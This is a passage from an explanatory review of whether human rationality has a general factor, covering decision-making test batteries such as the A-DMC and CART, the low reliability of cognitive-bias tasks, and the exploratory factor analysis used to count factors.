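The obvious remedy is a larger battery. Berthet, Autissier and de Gardelle (2022), in *Individual differences in decision-making*, noticed that studies using the A-DMC tended to support a general factor, while studies using classic bias tasks tended not to. They suspected that the A-DMC covered too few biases, so they kept its six tasks and added four bias tasks, which brought the number of bias tasks to seven out of ten. They also took care that the scores were reliable enough that poor measurement would not explain a weak result.

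Berthet and colleagues found that a single overall score was reasonable for the A-DMC tasks alone, but that two factors gave the best fit for all ten tasks. They named the factors using Stanovich's terms. A *mindware gap* is the absence of a rule or piece of knowledge that a problem requires, such as the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%. *Contaminated mindware* is something a person has learned that misleads them. On this account, someone can know most of the rules of good reasoning and still hold misleading beliefs, and a person's score on one factor would be a poor guide to their score on the other.

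Suppose that every rationality test belongs to one of two weakly related clusters, like the probability tests and choice tests imagined earlier. A researcher who happens to pick five tests from one cluster and one from the other will find a strong factor and one test that doesn't fit it, much as Bavolar found with overconfidence, and will probably blame that test. A researcher who picks five from each will find two factors. We would expect Berthet and colleagues' result if most of the A-DMC's tests came from one cluster.

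But the result depends on Berthet and colleagues' stated assumption that avoiding biases is part of decision-making competence. A defender of the A-DMC could reply that it was never a sample of all biases, and that a factor among its tasks is still real even if other tasks fall outside it. That would save the A-DMC factor but make it less general. Berthet and colleagues also chose two factors partly for their "conceptual fit", which is a matter of judgement. If two factors correlate, a broader factor might lie behind both. *The heuristics-and-biases inventory* goes too far in concluding from this study that there was "no longer evidence" of a general competence. Berthet and colleagues found only that one factor was not the best description of those ten tasks.

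Other batteries have produced different divisions. *Dimensions of Decision Making* (Ceschi et al., 2019) describes two. Weaver and Stewart found one factor for accuracy, meaning answers that match the facts, and another for consistency, meaning answers that fit together. Teovanović and colleagues, using a different set of bias tasks, distinguished "normative" rationality from "ecological" rationality, which concerns how well people's judgements suit their environment. The dimensions have varied with the tests, whereas if rationality had exactly two, we would expect roughly the same two from any sufficiently broad battery. For example, the A-DMC scores some tasks for accuracy and others for consistency, so those two factors should have appeared in its 2007 data, but the tasks did not divide that way.

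Narrow batteries tend to give simpler results. *Measuring decision-analytical competence* describes a test built only from tasks in decision analysis, the formal method of breaking a choice into its options, probabilities and values. One factor fitted acceptably, with about 500 participants across two online studies. That is useful for measuring how well people analyse decisions, but tasks drawn from a single method are likely to share a factor whether or not rationality as a whole has one.

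### The CART and its total score

The broadest battery is the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking (CART), which Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak introduced in their 2016 book, *The Rationality Quotient*. It has 20 subtests and takes about three hours. Stanovich told Hale (2016) in an interview that the subtests cover both instrumental and epistemic rationality. The battery also includes four questionnaires on thinking dispositions, such as willingness to consider evidence against one's own view, but these don't count towards the total score.

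A shorter version of the CART takes most people less than two hours and gives a good idea of what the full test covers. It has 11 subtests, according to *Associations among the Subtests*, a chapter of the book. One tests reasoning about probability and statistics, and another tests reasoning about scientific evidence. Stanovich, West and Toplak regard these two as the core of rational thinking. Four test whether people avoid "miserly processing", the habit of accepting an easy answer instead of working out a better one, as in the bat-and-ball problem. One tests basic skill with probabilities. The last four measure contaminated mindware, including superstition and belief in conspiracy theories.

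To cover so much ground, Stanovich, West and Toplak often chose a quick test over the best-known one. Scattered Thoughts' *notes on the rationality quotient toward a test of rational thinking* (2017) reports that they also criticised the A-DMC for relying heavily on how people process information and relatively little on what they know. Most of what the A-DMC measures is also in the CART. One exception is recognizing social norms, which they left out because it didn't fit Stanovich's theory of rational thinking. That theory divides the mind into fast automatic responses, the capacity to override them, and the disposition to use that capacity. Leaving social norms out of the A-DMC as well would have removed one of the two surviving tasks behind its second factor.

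The two batteries also combine their scores differently. The A-DMC's overall score is a plain average of the six tasks after the researchers put them on the same scale, so each task counts equally. The CART's creators instead gave each subtest a number of points and added them up. The two core reasoning subtests carry 38 points between them, so they influence the total much more than a subtest worth only a few. The choice of weights may make little difference. When Parker and colleagues compared a plain average of the youth tasks with an average weighted by principal components analysis, the two sets of scores correlated at .93.

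Scattered Thoughts reports that the 38-point core correlates at .79 with the rest of the CART. This is a strong correlation, so anyone with time for only two subtests would do well to choose the two in the core. But it doesn't show that all 20 subtests share a factor. The subtests with the most points and the widest spread of scores dominate the remaining total, so several smaller ones could be unrelated to everything else without lowering the correlation much.

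The CART's total doesn't require a general factor. A consumer price index includes bread, rent and fuel because households buy all three, whether or not their prices rise together. Similarly, Stanovich, West and Toplak can include probability and resistance to superstition because both belong to rational thinking as they define it. The total then measures how much of their list a person has mastered. But if there is no general factor, we can't infer much from the total about any rational skill that isn't on the list, and two people with the same score may have almost opposite strengths. Stanovich, West and Toplak raise the question of a general factor in their book but do little to answer it beyond a single principal components analysis.

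### Batteries from economics

Economists want to know whether the many ways people depart from the standard theory of choice have a few common causes. Their batteries therefore include fewer tests for errors of reasoning and more tests for anomalies in choices about money, risk and time.

In *The Empirical Relationship Between Nonstandard Economic Behaviors* (2019), Mark Dean and Pietro Ortoleva measured 11 of these behaviours in 190 people in a laboratory. They found strong links between particular anomalies but no single trait behind them all. Loss aversion (giving more weight to a loss than to an equal gain) correlated with the endowment effect (demanding more money to give up something than one would pay to get it). People who disliked gambles with unknown odds also tended to dislike compound lotteries, which are gambles whose prizes are further gambles. Most measures of attitudes to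 risk and to delay were also related.

In *Econographics* (2018), Jonathan Chapman and colleagues measured 21 behaviours in a representative sample of 1,000 Americans and reduced them to six components. Six is far more than psychologists usually find with the A-DMC, but the two results don't contradict each other, because Chapman and colleagues included measures of generosity and trust, and few people would regard low generosity as an error of reasoning. *The heuristics-and-biases inventory* likewise lists a 2022 study by Marc Oliver Rieger and colleagues among those that found several factors.

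Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman took an approach closer to the CART's. In *We Are All Behavioral, More or Less* (2019), they tested a national panel of American consumers for 17 possible biases and counted how many each person showed. The count gives each person a single score, but as with the CART, that score doesn't show that the biases have a common cause.

### Preferences and mistakes

Economists can include any preference they find interesting, because they don't have to mark it right or wrong. A psychologist who wants a rationality score has to decide which preferences are failures. Ambiguity aversion, the dislike of unknown odds that Dean and Ortoleva measured, is a hard case. Suppose one urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Anna can win $100 by drawing a red ball, and she prefers to draw from the first urn. When the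 prize is for a black ball instead, she still prefers the first urn.

*The heuristics-and-biases inventory* excludes ambiguity aversion because it classes it, like risk aversion, as a preference rather than a rationality failure. The comparison is doubtful. Expected utility theory allows Anna to prefer a sure $50 to a coin flip for $100, but it doesn't allow both of her choices between the urns. If she avoids the second urn when red wins because she thinks red has less than a 50% chance there, she must think black has more than a 50% chance, and should choose that urn when black wins. Anna might reply that she dislikes not knowing the odds, and some philosophers and economists think that reasonable. Whether she has made a mistake depends on how strictly one reads the normative standard. The review calls its exclusions "somewhat arbitrary", and even includes ambiguity aversion in a later list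 of biases that researchers have measured with only one question.

The choice of tests can change the number of factors. If ambiguity aversion correlates with dislike of compound lotteries but only weakly with answers to the Linda or virus problems, including both attitudes to gambling in the battery may add a second factor.

### Repeated and discarded tests

A researcher can also create a factor by accident, by including several versions of nearly the same test. Suppose that six tests, one of them on framing, all correlate with one another at .16, as they would if each loaded at .4 on a single factor. The leading principal component captures 30% of their variance, and each test correlates with it at .55. The researcher then adds three more framing tests. The four framing tests correlate at .60 with one another, but still at only .16 with the other five. The leading component now captures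 35% of the variance, so the battery looks more unified than before. But each framing test now correlates with that component at .80, and the other five tests at only .34, so the apparent general factor is mostly a framing factor.

Similar formats can have the same effect as similar content. Four of the 11 subtests in the short CART measure contaminated mindware, and people answer all four by rating how far they agree with statements. If those four formed a factor, it might reflect a real tendency to pick up bad ideas, or merely a tendency to agree with statements. The A-DMC's creators tried to avoid this problem by varying the format. People estimate percentages in one task, rate options in another and pick products in a third. This may be one reason the correlations between the tasks are so low.

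Discarding tests can bias the result. The seventh task in the original A-DMC, path independence, tested whether people choose differently when a gamble has two stages instead of one. Bavolar explains that its creators dropped it because it had low loadings and low correlations with the other tasks. UBC Sauder also mentions low reliability, which is a good reason to drop a test, since noisy scores correlate only weakly with other scores. Low loadings are a good reason only if one already assumes that the tests should share a factor. If researchers remove every test that fails to correlate with the rest, the remaining tests will all correlate positively even if tests of rationality as a whole do not.

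## Scoring the tests and checking their reliability

A test's reliability is the share of the variance in its scores that is not measurement error, so at a reliability of .45, more than half of the variance is error. Researchers can estimate reliability by giving people the test again some weeks later and correlating the two sets of scores (test–retest reliability), or by checking how consistently people answer the questions within the test. The usual measure of this consistency is Cronbach's alpha, which rises with the number of questions and the average correlation between them. Classic bias problems often have low reliability by either method, because the psychologists who devised them weren't trying to compare individuals.

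### Tests built for groups

Tversky and Kahneman's disease experiment compared two groups, so its results don't show which individuals the wording swayed. *Measuring Individual Differences in Decision Biases* (Aczel, Bago and colleagues, 2015) sorts bias tasks by how they reveal the error. In some, such as the Linda problem, a single answer is enough. In others, the researcher compares two answers from the same person. The rest reveal a bias only when researchers compare groups, so researchers who want individual scores have to redesign them.

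Some tasks are hard to redesign so that one person can answer both versions. An example is the test for status quo bias, the tendency to favour whatever option is already in place. In the standard experiment, researchers tell one group which option that is, but not the other. If a participant answers the version without this information first, their answer may become the status quo for the second version. If they answer it last, what they have already read may influence their choice.

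Another weakness of problems with a single diagnostic answer is that a battery often includes only one per bias, so a test-taker may pass it by luck. A guesser gets a two-option question right half the time and an open-ended one almost never. The scoring may also treat different errors as the same. In one problem that Aczel and colleagues criticise, a slot machine pays out about 1 time in 10, and Lori has just won three times running. People who commit the gambler's fallacy think her next win is now less likely. But the researchers who used the problem also gave no credit to people who made the opposite mistake and thought it more likely.

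A question demonstrates a bias most impressively when nearly everyone fails it, but such a question is little use for measuring how people differ. The variance of a pass-or-fail question is p(1 − p), where p is the proportion who pass, so it is .25 when half of people pass and only about .05 when 5% do.

### Asking the same person twice

*The heuristics-and-biases inventory* quotes Kahneman's reason for preferring to compare groups: "Much of life resembles a between-subjects experiment." We usually see a choice in only one wording. A participant who sees both may guess the purpose and take care to be consistent. A framing test for individuals would then partly measure who notices the repetition. That might be one reason why the consistent students in Stanovich and West's study had higher ability scores. If several tests in a battery depend on noticing repetition, they could share a factor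 for that reason alone.

The evidence for Kahneman's worry is mixed. Aczel and colleagues report that framing effects are consistently weaker when the same people answer both versions, but *The heuristics-and-biases inventory* reports that within-person effects are not always smaller. Both cite the same 2005 meta-analysis by Gambara and Piñon. As a precaution, researchers usually put the two versions at opposite ends of the session, or even a week apart.

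Researchers then have to turn the two answers to each framing problem into a score. Suppose Anna rates four pairs of problems from 1 (definitely the sure option) to 6 (definitely the gamble). She gives 2, 3, 2 and 5 when the outcomes are described as gains, and 4, 2, 5 and 4 when the same outcomes are described as losses. From gains to losses, her ratings change by +2, −1, +3 and −1. The A-DMC ignores the signs and averages the sizes of the changes, which gives 1.75. Berthet (2021), in *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases*, keeps the signs, which gives 0.75. He does so because prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of choice under risk, predicts a shift towards gambling when outcomes are losses.

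The choice matters because someone who picked numbers at random would average about 1.9 by the A-DMC's method, slightly worse than Anna, but about 0 by Berthet's. Yet in Berthet's first study, the unsigned score was more reliable, with an alpha of .50 compared with .15 for the signed score. This may be because carelessness, or a tendency to choose the ends of the scale, is a stable habit, which would make the unsigned score more reliable even if it didn't measure what it is supposed to measure.

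### The reliability of a difference

Subtracting one score from another usually makes the result less reliable than either. Suppose two scores have the same spread, reliabilities r₁ and r₂, and a correlation of c with each other. According to the formula given in *Piecewise latent growth modeling as the methodological standard for evaluation research*,

reliability of the difference = (r₁ + r₂ − 2c) ÷ (2 − 2c)

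If two scores each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is c, the variance of their difference is 2 − 2c, because subtraction removes what the scores have in common. The measurement errors remain, and because they are unrelated, their variances add up to (1 − r₁) + (1 − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the scores' reliabilities. Subtracting this error variance from the total leaves r₁ + r₂ − 2c, the variance of the true differences.

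If two standardized scores each have a reliability of .80 and correlate at .70, their difference has a variance of .60, of which .40 is error, so its reliability is .33. If the scores correlated at .20, the reliability of the difference would be .75. Difference scores are therefore least reliable when the two conditions are very similar, as the two versions of a framing problem are meant to be.

Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, found this with a standard test of attention. Students reported which way an arrow pointed while the arrows around it pointed the same way or the opposite way, and they repeated the test three weeks later. Their speeds in the two conditions had reliabilities of .74 and .66, but the difference between the speeds, which is supposed to measure resistance to distraction, had a reliability of .40. *The Relationship between Stroop and Stop-Signal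 Measures of Inhibition in Adolescents* reports a much larger drop in a colour-naming task, from above .90 for the speeds to between .02 and .25 for the scores derived by comparing them.

### Large effects and small differences between people

The "reliability paradox" is the finding that tasks with dependable average effects often rank individuals poorly. Hedge and colleagues attribute it to how experimenters choose tasks. An effect is easiest to detect when everyone shows it to about the same degree, so the tasks that stay in use tend to be ones on which people vary little. But reliability is the variance of people's true scores divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance. If the error variance is 4, a true variance of 12 gives a reliability of .75, while a true variance of 1 gives only .20, even though the measurement is equally precise.

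Anchoring is probably the best example of a bias that has a large average effect but is hard to measure reliably in individuals. People who first consider an arbitrary number, the anchor, give estimates that are too close to it. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis, puts the average gap between estimates after high and low anchors at about 0.83 standard deviations. Weber and Röseler (2025), in *Testing the Reliability of Anchoring Susceptibility Scores*, asked 78 people for 17 estimates, such as the top speed of a German express train. They explained anchoring beforehand and told participants to resist it, but 14 of the 17 questions still showed the effect, with gaps of 0.60 to 1.67 standard deviations. They then scored each person's susceptibility in four ways. One score had a reliability (alpha) of .15, and the other three had none.

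That sample was small and the questions were deliberately varied, so differences in knowledge may have outweighed differences in susceptibility. But reliability was not much better when Röseler, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, combined 41 studies with 9,825 participants. Scores on different anchoring questions correlated at about .13 on average, so six questions, the median number in these studies, would have a combined reliability of just under .5. Studies with higher correlations were often measuring something other than susceptibility to anchoring, such as a tendency to give large numbers.

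Some researchers have obtained more reliable scores with a different procedure, developed by Teovanović and colleagues. Suppose Anna guesses that 2,000 babies are born in France each day. She then answers whether the true figure is above or below 1,000, and revises her guess to 1,800. She has moved a fifth of the way from her first guess to the anchor of 1,000, so she scores .20. Teovanović and colleagues reported a reliability of .77 with 24 questions, and Berthet got .68 with 12. Röseler and colleagues object that Anna's first guess acts as a second anchor, and that the score measures how readily she takes advice. If they are right, we can learn little about ordinary anchoring from a correlation between this score and another bias.

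The reliability paradox does not always hold. Krajcsi (2026), in *Reliability and statistical power*, shows that the size of an average effect and the reliability of individual scores are mathematically independent. The power to detect an average effect depends on the sum of the true variance and the error variance, while reliability depends on their ratio, which can't be worked out from the sum. He adds that researchers have mostly demonstrated the paradox with difference scores, so it may be less common than it looks. Better test design can also improve reliability. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* describes redesigned attention tests that measure individuals reliably in under 100 trials each.

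### How noise weakens correlations

Low reliability would be only a nuisance if it blurred each test separately. But it also hides relationships between tests, by an amount that Spearman worked out in 1904:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

Suppose resistance to framing and resistance to sunk costs truly correlate at .50, and each test has a reliability of .45, the average for the behavioural measures in Hedge and colleagues' study. The observed correlation would be .50 × √(.45 × .45), or about .23. Even if the two tests measured the same thing, they would correlate at only .45.

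Low reliability also shrinks factor loadings. If a test's loading would be .70 with error-free scores, a reliability of .45 lowers it to .70 × √.45, or about .47. The factor then explains 22% of the variance in the test's scores instead of 49%. So researchers need to know how reliable the tests are before they can conclude from weak loadings that a general factor is weak.

Researchers can correct for attenuation by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. In the 2007 study of the A-DMC, alphas ranged from .54 to .77, and the six surviving tasks correlated at .21 on average. Correction would raise that average to between .27 and .39, which makes a common factor look more substantial. But the correlation of −.01 between framing and sunk costs becomes only −.02. If the true correlation between those two tasks were .50, their alphas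 of .62 and .54 would imply an observed correlation of about .29.

Correcting for unreliability can't make up for a small sample. If 100 people produce a correlation of .23, the 95% confidence interval runs from about .03 to .41. Dividing by .45 widens it to about .07 to .90, so the true correlation could be close to zero or close to one. The corrected correlation also depends on which reliability estimate we use. *The heuristics-and-biases inventory* lists alphas of .76 and .85 for the framing test in Berthet and colleagues' ten-task battery, but a test–retest reliability of only .45. The lower figure produces a much larger correction. It is the right one for studying lasting traits, but not for studying only what people's answers had in common on the day.

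The formula also assumes that the errors on the two tests are unrelated. Boredom that lasts the whole session breaks this assumption and makes the correlation too high even before correction. Correction also magnifies negative correlations as well as positive ones. Hedge and colleagues applied the formula to four tests that psychologists often treat as measures of a single ability to control one's responses. One correlation rose from .52 to .90, as we would expect if those two tests measured nearly the same thing. Another went from −.14 to −.31, which is hard to reconcile with one shared ability.

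### Different questions about the same biases

Aczel and colleagues wanted to know whether it matters which question a researcher uses to measure each bias. In their first study, 1,279 people, mostly Hungarian university students, took one of two questionnaires. Both had one question for each of the same 13 biases, but the wording differed. The researchers excluded 102 people who had misunderstood or not tried.

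The researchers wrote the questions to avoid the faults they had found in earlier tests. Each question had four options, so a guesser had a 25% chance of getting it right, and every wrong option was meant to reflect the bias being tested. The problems put participants in charge of important business decisions to make them care about the answers. In the problem on the gambler's fallacy, for example, participants manage a property firm's finances and use a broker whose deals make a profit 60% of the time. The last nine deals have failed, and participants are asked for the chance that the tenth succeeds. The options were 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, so any answer above 60% suggested that the participant thought success was overdue.

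Despite this care, the total scores on the two questionnaires had alphas of only .37 and .23. With 13 questions, these alphas imply average correlations between questions of about .04 and .02.

The factor analysis was no more encouraging. Different rules for choosing the number of factors gave one, six or seven for the first questionnaire, and the researchers settled on four after dropping five biases that did not load on any factor. Sunk costs, outcome bias and the gambler's fallacy shared a factor, while anchoring had its own. The same analysis of the second questionnaire grouped the biases differently. Outcome bias and the gambler's fallacy each had their own factor, anchoring shared one with base-rate neglect, and sunk costs did not load on any.

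Other differences between the questionnaires are easier to interpret. On the conjunction problem, 32% answered correctly in one version and 8% in the other. Avoiding base-rate neglect correlated with CRT scores at .23 in one version and at zero in the other.

Rewriting the questions may have spoiled them, so in a second study Aczel and colleagues took three questions from the literature for each of seven biases and divided them among three questionnaires. They recruited 527 English speakers through an online work platform and paid them 30 cents each. The alphas were even lower, at .08, .16 and about zero. Framing formed its own factor in all three questionnaires, but base-rate neglect shared a factor with different biases in each. One question about sample size, which tests whether people realise that small samples vary more, correlated with the CRT at −.34, so people who did better on one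 tended to do worse on the other. The other two sample-size questions had correlations with the CRT close to zero. Only 17% of people answered one version correctly, compared with 82% for another.

Aczel and colleagues conclude that questions about the same bias are not interchangeable, and that the poor alphas are evidence against a general factor. The differences in difficulty and in correlations with the CRT support the first conclusion well. The shifting factors are weaker evidence for it because, with correlations this low and fewer than 200 people per questionnaire in the second study, the factors might have shifted even if everyone had answered the same questions.

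The argument against a general factor is weaker still. No participant answered two questions about the same bias, so the reliability of a single question can't be estimated from the study. If each question had a reliability of .10, the questions would correlate at only .10 even if all the biases were a single trait. The observed correlations were lower than that, which suggests that a single trait explains little, but we can't tell how much of their weakness is due to noise.

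### Several questions per bias

The obvious remedy is to ask several questions about each bias and check the reliability of each score separately. Berthet tried this in three studies. In the first, 157 French psychology students were tested for eight biases, and most of the tests were shorter than the versions earlier researchers had used. He then revised five of the tests and gave them to two new groups of about 100 people. The table shows the reliabilities, which are all alphas or similar measures of agreement within a test.

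| Bias | First study | Revised test |
|---|---|---|
| Base-rate neglect | .70 | – |
| Anchoring | .68 | – |
| Outcome bias | .57 | .85 |
| Hindsight bias | .45 | .62 |
| Overconfidence | .36 | .81 |
| Sunk costs | .35 | .08 |
| Framing | .15 | .74 |
| Belief bias (syllogisms) | −.15 | – |

(A negative alpha means that the questions correlated negatively on average, so the test had no usable reliability.)

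For framing, Berthet doubled the number of pairs from four to eight and changed the story between the two versions, so that an out-of-control car in one became a runaway train in the other. The average effect grew from 0.23 to 1.05 standard deviations. Doubling the length of a test with a reliability of .15 should raise its reliability only to about .26, so most of the improvement in reliability must have come from something other than length. The new stories probably helped, because people who don't notice the repetition have no reason to force their answers to agree. The new participants were also older and more varied, which tends to raise reliability. A drawback of changing the story is that a person who treats a car differently from a train has not strictly contradicted herself.

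The original overconfidence test failed because it subtracted participants' accuracy from their confidence. Their confidence was reliable (.78), but their accuracy on 25 assorted general knowledge questions was not (.25). Berthet replaced those questions with matrix and verbal reasoning puzzles, which measure accuracy much more reliably. But such puzzles are a kind of intelligence test, and doing well on them lowers the overconfidence score unless confidence rises just as much. The new score may therefore be related to intelligence partly because of how it is calculated.

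Berthet's sunk-cost test remained unreliable. He doubts that its shorter length was to blame, but halving the A-DMC's ten-item test, which has a reliability of .54, should give about .37, almost exactly what he first found. The drop to .08 with new questions is harder to explain. He also reports average sunk-cost effects of 2.76 and 2.99 standard deviations, but these measure how far the average ratings, 3.73 and 3.61, were from 1, the best possible rating on a six-point scale. A group that picked numbers at random would average 3.5 and show an effect at least as large, so these results are not a clear case of the reliability paradox.

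In the second study, the tests of framing, overconfidence and outcome bias had reliabilities of .74 to .85, but they still correlated with each other at only .06, −.10 and .08. Correcting for unreliability barely changes these correlations, so noise in the scores can't explain why they are so low. With 104 participants, though, each correlation has a margin of error of about .19, so true correlations of .2 or even .3 remain possible.

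Few researchers have checked their tests as carefully. *The heuristics-and-biases inventory*, by Berthet and Vincent de Gardelle, reviewed 108 studies, of which 78 used several questions for at least one bias. Only 14 of those 78 reported how reliable the scores were. For 11 biases, researchers had only ever used a single question, so they could not check whether answers to different questions agreed. Only two studies had tested the same people again later.

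Berthet and de Gardelle conclude that reliability is "most often" above .70, a common standard. This is only narrowly true of the figures they list, where 47 of the 86 alphas and similar values reach .70. Seven of the eight values for statistical base-rate neglect and eight of the ten for overconfidence reach the standard, but only three of the nine for framing and one of the seven for sunk costs do. Framing and sunk costs are two of the three bias tasks in the A-DMC, so weak correlations involving them are especially hard to interpret.

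*The heuristics-and-biases inventory* warns that publication bias may have inflated the reported reliability figures, because researchers who find poor reliability have less reason to report it and may struggle to publish at all. In the 64 studies that used several questions but reported no reliability, a weak correlation could mean that the biases are unrelated or that the scores were too noisy to show a relationship.

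## Counting the factors

Researchers must decide how many factors are needed to account for the correlations between their tests. Seven tests give 21 correlations and seventeen give 136, too many to judge by eye. The usual tool is exploratory factor analysis, which uses the correlations to estimate how many factors there are and which tests belong to each. The researcher still has to make several decisions during the analysis, so two competent people can get different answers from the same correlations.

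### Eigenvalues

The analysis first finds the weighted sum of the standardised test scores that varies most from person to person. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise bigger weights would always give more variance. The variance of this sum is the first eigenvalue of the correlation table. The second eigenvalue is the largest variance of any such sum that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on until there are as many eigenvalues as tests. Each standardised test has a variance of 1, so the eigenvalues of seven tests always add up to 7.

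Suppose seven tests, each with a variance of 1, all correlate at .10. Because the correlations are equal, the weighted sum with the largest variance gives every test the same weight, so it is the plain total, rescaled. The variance of the total is 7 for the tests themselves plus 2 × .10 for each of the 21 pairs, or 11.2. Rescaling divides this by 7, so the first eigenvalue is 1.6, or 23% of the variance in the seven tests. If the tests all correlate at .50 instead, the total has a variance of 28 and the first eigenvalue is 4.0, or 57%.

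The same sums show how well the total measures whatever the tests share. If a single factor produces the correlations of .10, each test's loading is √.10, or about .32, and the factor contributes 7² × .10 = 4.9 to the total's variance of 11.2. The total's reliability as a measure of the factor is therefore about .44, and more than half of its variance comes from other sources, even if each test measures its own bias perfectly. With correlations of .50, the factor contributes 24.5 out of 28, and the reliability is about .88.

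Like the A-DMC percentages, the figure of 23% overstates the strength of the common factor because it includes some of each test's specific variance. A common factor with loadings of .32 explains only 10% of the variance in each test. The overstatement shrinks as the common factor gets stronger, and when the correlations are .50 the two figures are 57% and 50%.

Kovacs and Conway (2019) point out, in a discussion of intelligence tests, that a general factor follows mathematically whenever all the correlations are positive. Finding a general factor of some size is therefore not an achievement in itself. Statistically, the factor is a more sophisticated way of restating that the correlations are all positive. They warn of an "illusion of explanation" when psychologists treat it as the psychological cause of the correlations.

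### How many factors to keep

An old rule of thumb is to keep every factor whose eigenvalue is above 1, since a factor with a smaller eigenvalue captures less variance than a single test. But this rule can keep factors that arise only by chance. If seven tests were completely unrelated, all seven eigenvalues would equal 1 in the whole population. In any sample, however, some correlations would be slightly positive and others slightly negative, which would spread out the eigenvalues and push several above 1.

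Parallel analysis corrects for this. The researcher generates many sets of random scores by computer, with the same number of people and tests as the real data, and calculates the eigenvalues of each set. The first real eigenvalue must exceed the typical first eigenvalue from the random sets, the second must exceed the typical second, and so on. For seven tests and about 240 people, the largest random eigenvalue averages roughly 1.25, so a real eigenvalue of 1.6 is well above what chance would produce. With 50 people, that average is about 1.6, so the same weak factor would be hard to tell from chance.

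A factor that passes is therefore probably not an accident of sampling, but in a large sample even a factor too weak to be useful can pass. The rules also disagree most when correlations are low, because many eigenvalues are then close to the cut-off. This is how Aczel and colleagues could get one, six or seven factors from a single questionnaire.

### Rotation and naming

In the earlier example, the two probability tests and two choice tests correlated at .60 within each pair and .10 across the pairs. Many different two-factor solutions reproduce these correlations exactly. The table gives two of them.

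| | Factor 1 | Factor 2 | Factor 1, rotated | Factor 2, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linda problem | .59 | .50 | .77 | .06 |
| Virus problem | .59 | .50 | .77 | .06 |
| First choice test | .59 | −.50 | .06 | .77 |
| Second choice test | .59 | −.50 | .06 | .77 |

With two uncorrelated factors, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings on the first factor plus the product of their loadings on the second. Before rotation, that gives .35 + .25 = .60 for Linda and the virus, and .35 − .25 = .10 for Linda and either choice test. The rotated loadings give the same correlations, apart from rounding. Taken alone, the unrotated loadings in the left half of the table suggest a general factor of rationality and a lesser contrast between judging and choosing, whereas the rotated loadings in the right half suggest two separate skills and no general factor.

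Rotated and unrotated solutions fit the data equally well, so the data can't show which is right. Researchers usually prefer a rotated solution, in which each test loads highly on one factor and near zero on the others, because it is easier to interpret. But if there is a general factor, this kind of rotation tends to spread it across several factors. The absence of a general factor from a rotated solution is therefore only weak evidence against one. How strongly the clusters of tests correlate with each other is better evidence.

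An oblique rotation shows this directly, since it allows the factors to correlate. In the example, the probability tests would have loadings of .77 on one factor and zero on the other, the choice tests would have the reverse, and the two factors would correlate at .17. A broader factor behind both would be a natural explanation if they correlated at .70, but it has little to explain when the correlation is only .17.

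The last step is to name the factors, and the mathematics does not determine the names. The researcher looks for something that the tests with high loadings share and the other tests lack. With four or five tests on a factor, there are usually several candidates, such as the subject matter, the answer format or the amount of arithmetic. A name drawn from a theory can make a factor look better established than it is.

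### Three tests always agree

Some batteries are so small that even the number of factors is beyond testing. Three tests from a battery by Alexander Burgoyne and colleagues correlated at .49, .29 and .19. Call the tests X, Y and Z, with X and Y correlating at .49, Y and Z at .29, and X and Z at .19. Their loadings under the one-factor model come from the same calculation as test A's did earlier, in which the loadings of the other two tests cancel:

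loading of X = √(.49 × .19 ÷ .29) ≈ .57

loading of Y = √(.49 × .29 ÷ .19) ≈ .86

loading of Z = √(.29 × .19 ÷ .49) ≈ .34

These loadings reproduce the three correlations perfectly, but that is no evidence for the model, because three unknown loadings can nearly always be adjusted to match three correlations. The exceptions are cases where the formula gives an impossible loading, such as one above 1. Suppose that X and Y both need arithmetic, Y and Z both need careful reading, X and Z both depend on patience, and no influence is common to all three tests. Those three separate causes could produce exactly the same correlations, and the one-factor model would still fit perfectly even though it was false.

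With four tests, a one-factor model has to reproduce six correlations from only four loadings, so it can fail. With seven tests, it has to reproduce 21 correlations from seven loadings, which leaves 14 constraints that the data could violate. The same arithmetic applies when a general factor is placed above other correlated factors. If there are only three of them, the model has three loadings for three correlations, so the general factor will reproduce the correlations whether or not it exists.

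### Seven biases with reliable scores

In 2015, Teovanović, Goran Knežević and Lazar Stankov published the best-known attempt to count the factors among classic biases. They built new scales for seven biases: anchoring, belief bias, overconfidence, base-rate neglect, outcome bias, the sunk cost effect and hindsight bias, which is the tendency to revise one's memory of a forecast once the outcome is known. The scales had dozens of items each on average, and 243 undergraduates completed them. The group as a whole showed every bias. All the scales except the one for hindsight bias had alphas above .70.

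Despite this, the correlations among the biases were all below .20. The first eigenvalue could therefore have been at most 1 + 6 × .20 = 2.2, or 31% of the variance. If every correlation had been .20, each bias would have had a loading of about .45 on the common factor, which would have explained a fifth of its variance. The actual correlations were lower, so the factor must have been weaker than this.

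The exploratory analysis produced two factors, but Teovanović, Knežević and Stankov describe their robustness as doubtful. They conclude that most of the reliable variance in each test is specific to that test and that a one-factor model of rational behaviour "is not plausible". In a later summary, Teovanović adds that Stanovich and West never claimed a strong single dimension. The argument is therefore against a strong general factor, since a weak one, with loadings of about .3, is compatible with correlations below .20.

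The two factors also appear in other work, despite those doubts. In *Susceptibility to Cognitive Biases*, a doctoral dissertation on the same seven biases, Teovanović (2013) had already found two components and called them normative and ecological rationality. Ceschi et al. describe people with high scores on the second as more prone to move their first answers towards information they receive afterwards, as in anchoring and hindsight bias. That description suggests that the second factor, which rests on those two tests, may reflect only their shared procedure. Both tests ask people for an answer, show them something and then ask again, so anyone who readily revises their answers will score high on both.

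### Coherence and accuracy

All seven of those biases involve breaking a rule or being inconsistent. Elise Weaver and Thomas Stewart, judgement researchers at Albany, asked whether people who follow the rules also get the facts right. Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, call the first standard "coherence" and the second "correspondence".

A person can do well on coherence and badly on accuracy, or the reverse. Suppose Anna puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 80% and the chance of no rain at 30%. Her numbers add up to 110%, so they are incoherent. Ben says 10% and 90%, which is coherent. If it rains, Anna's numbers were much closer to the truth than Ben's.

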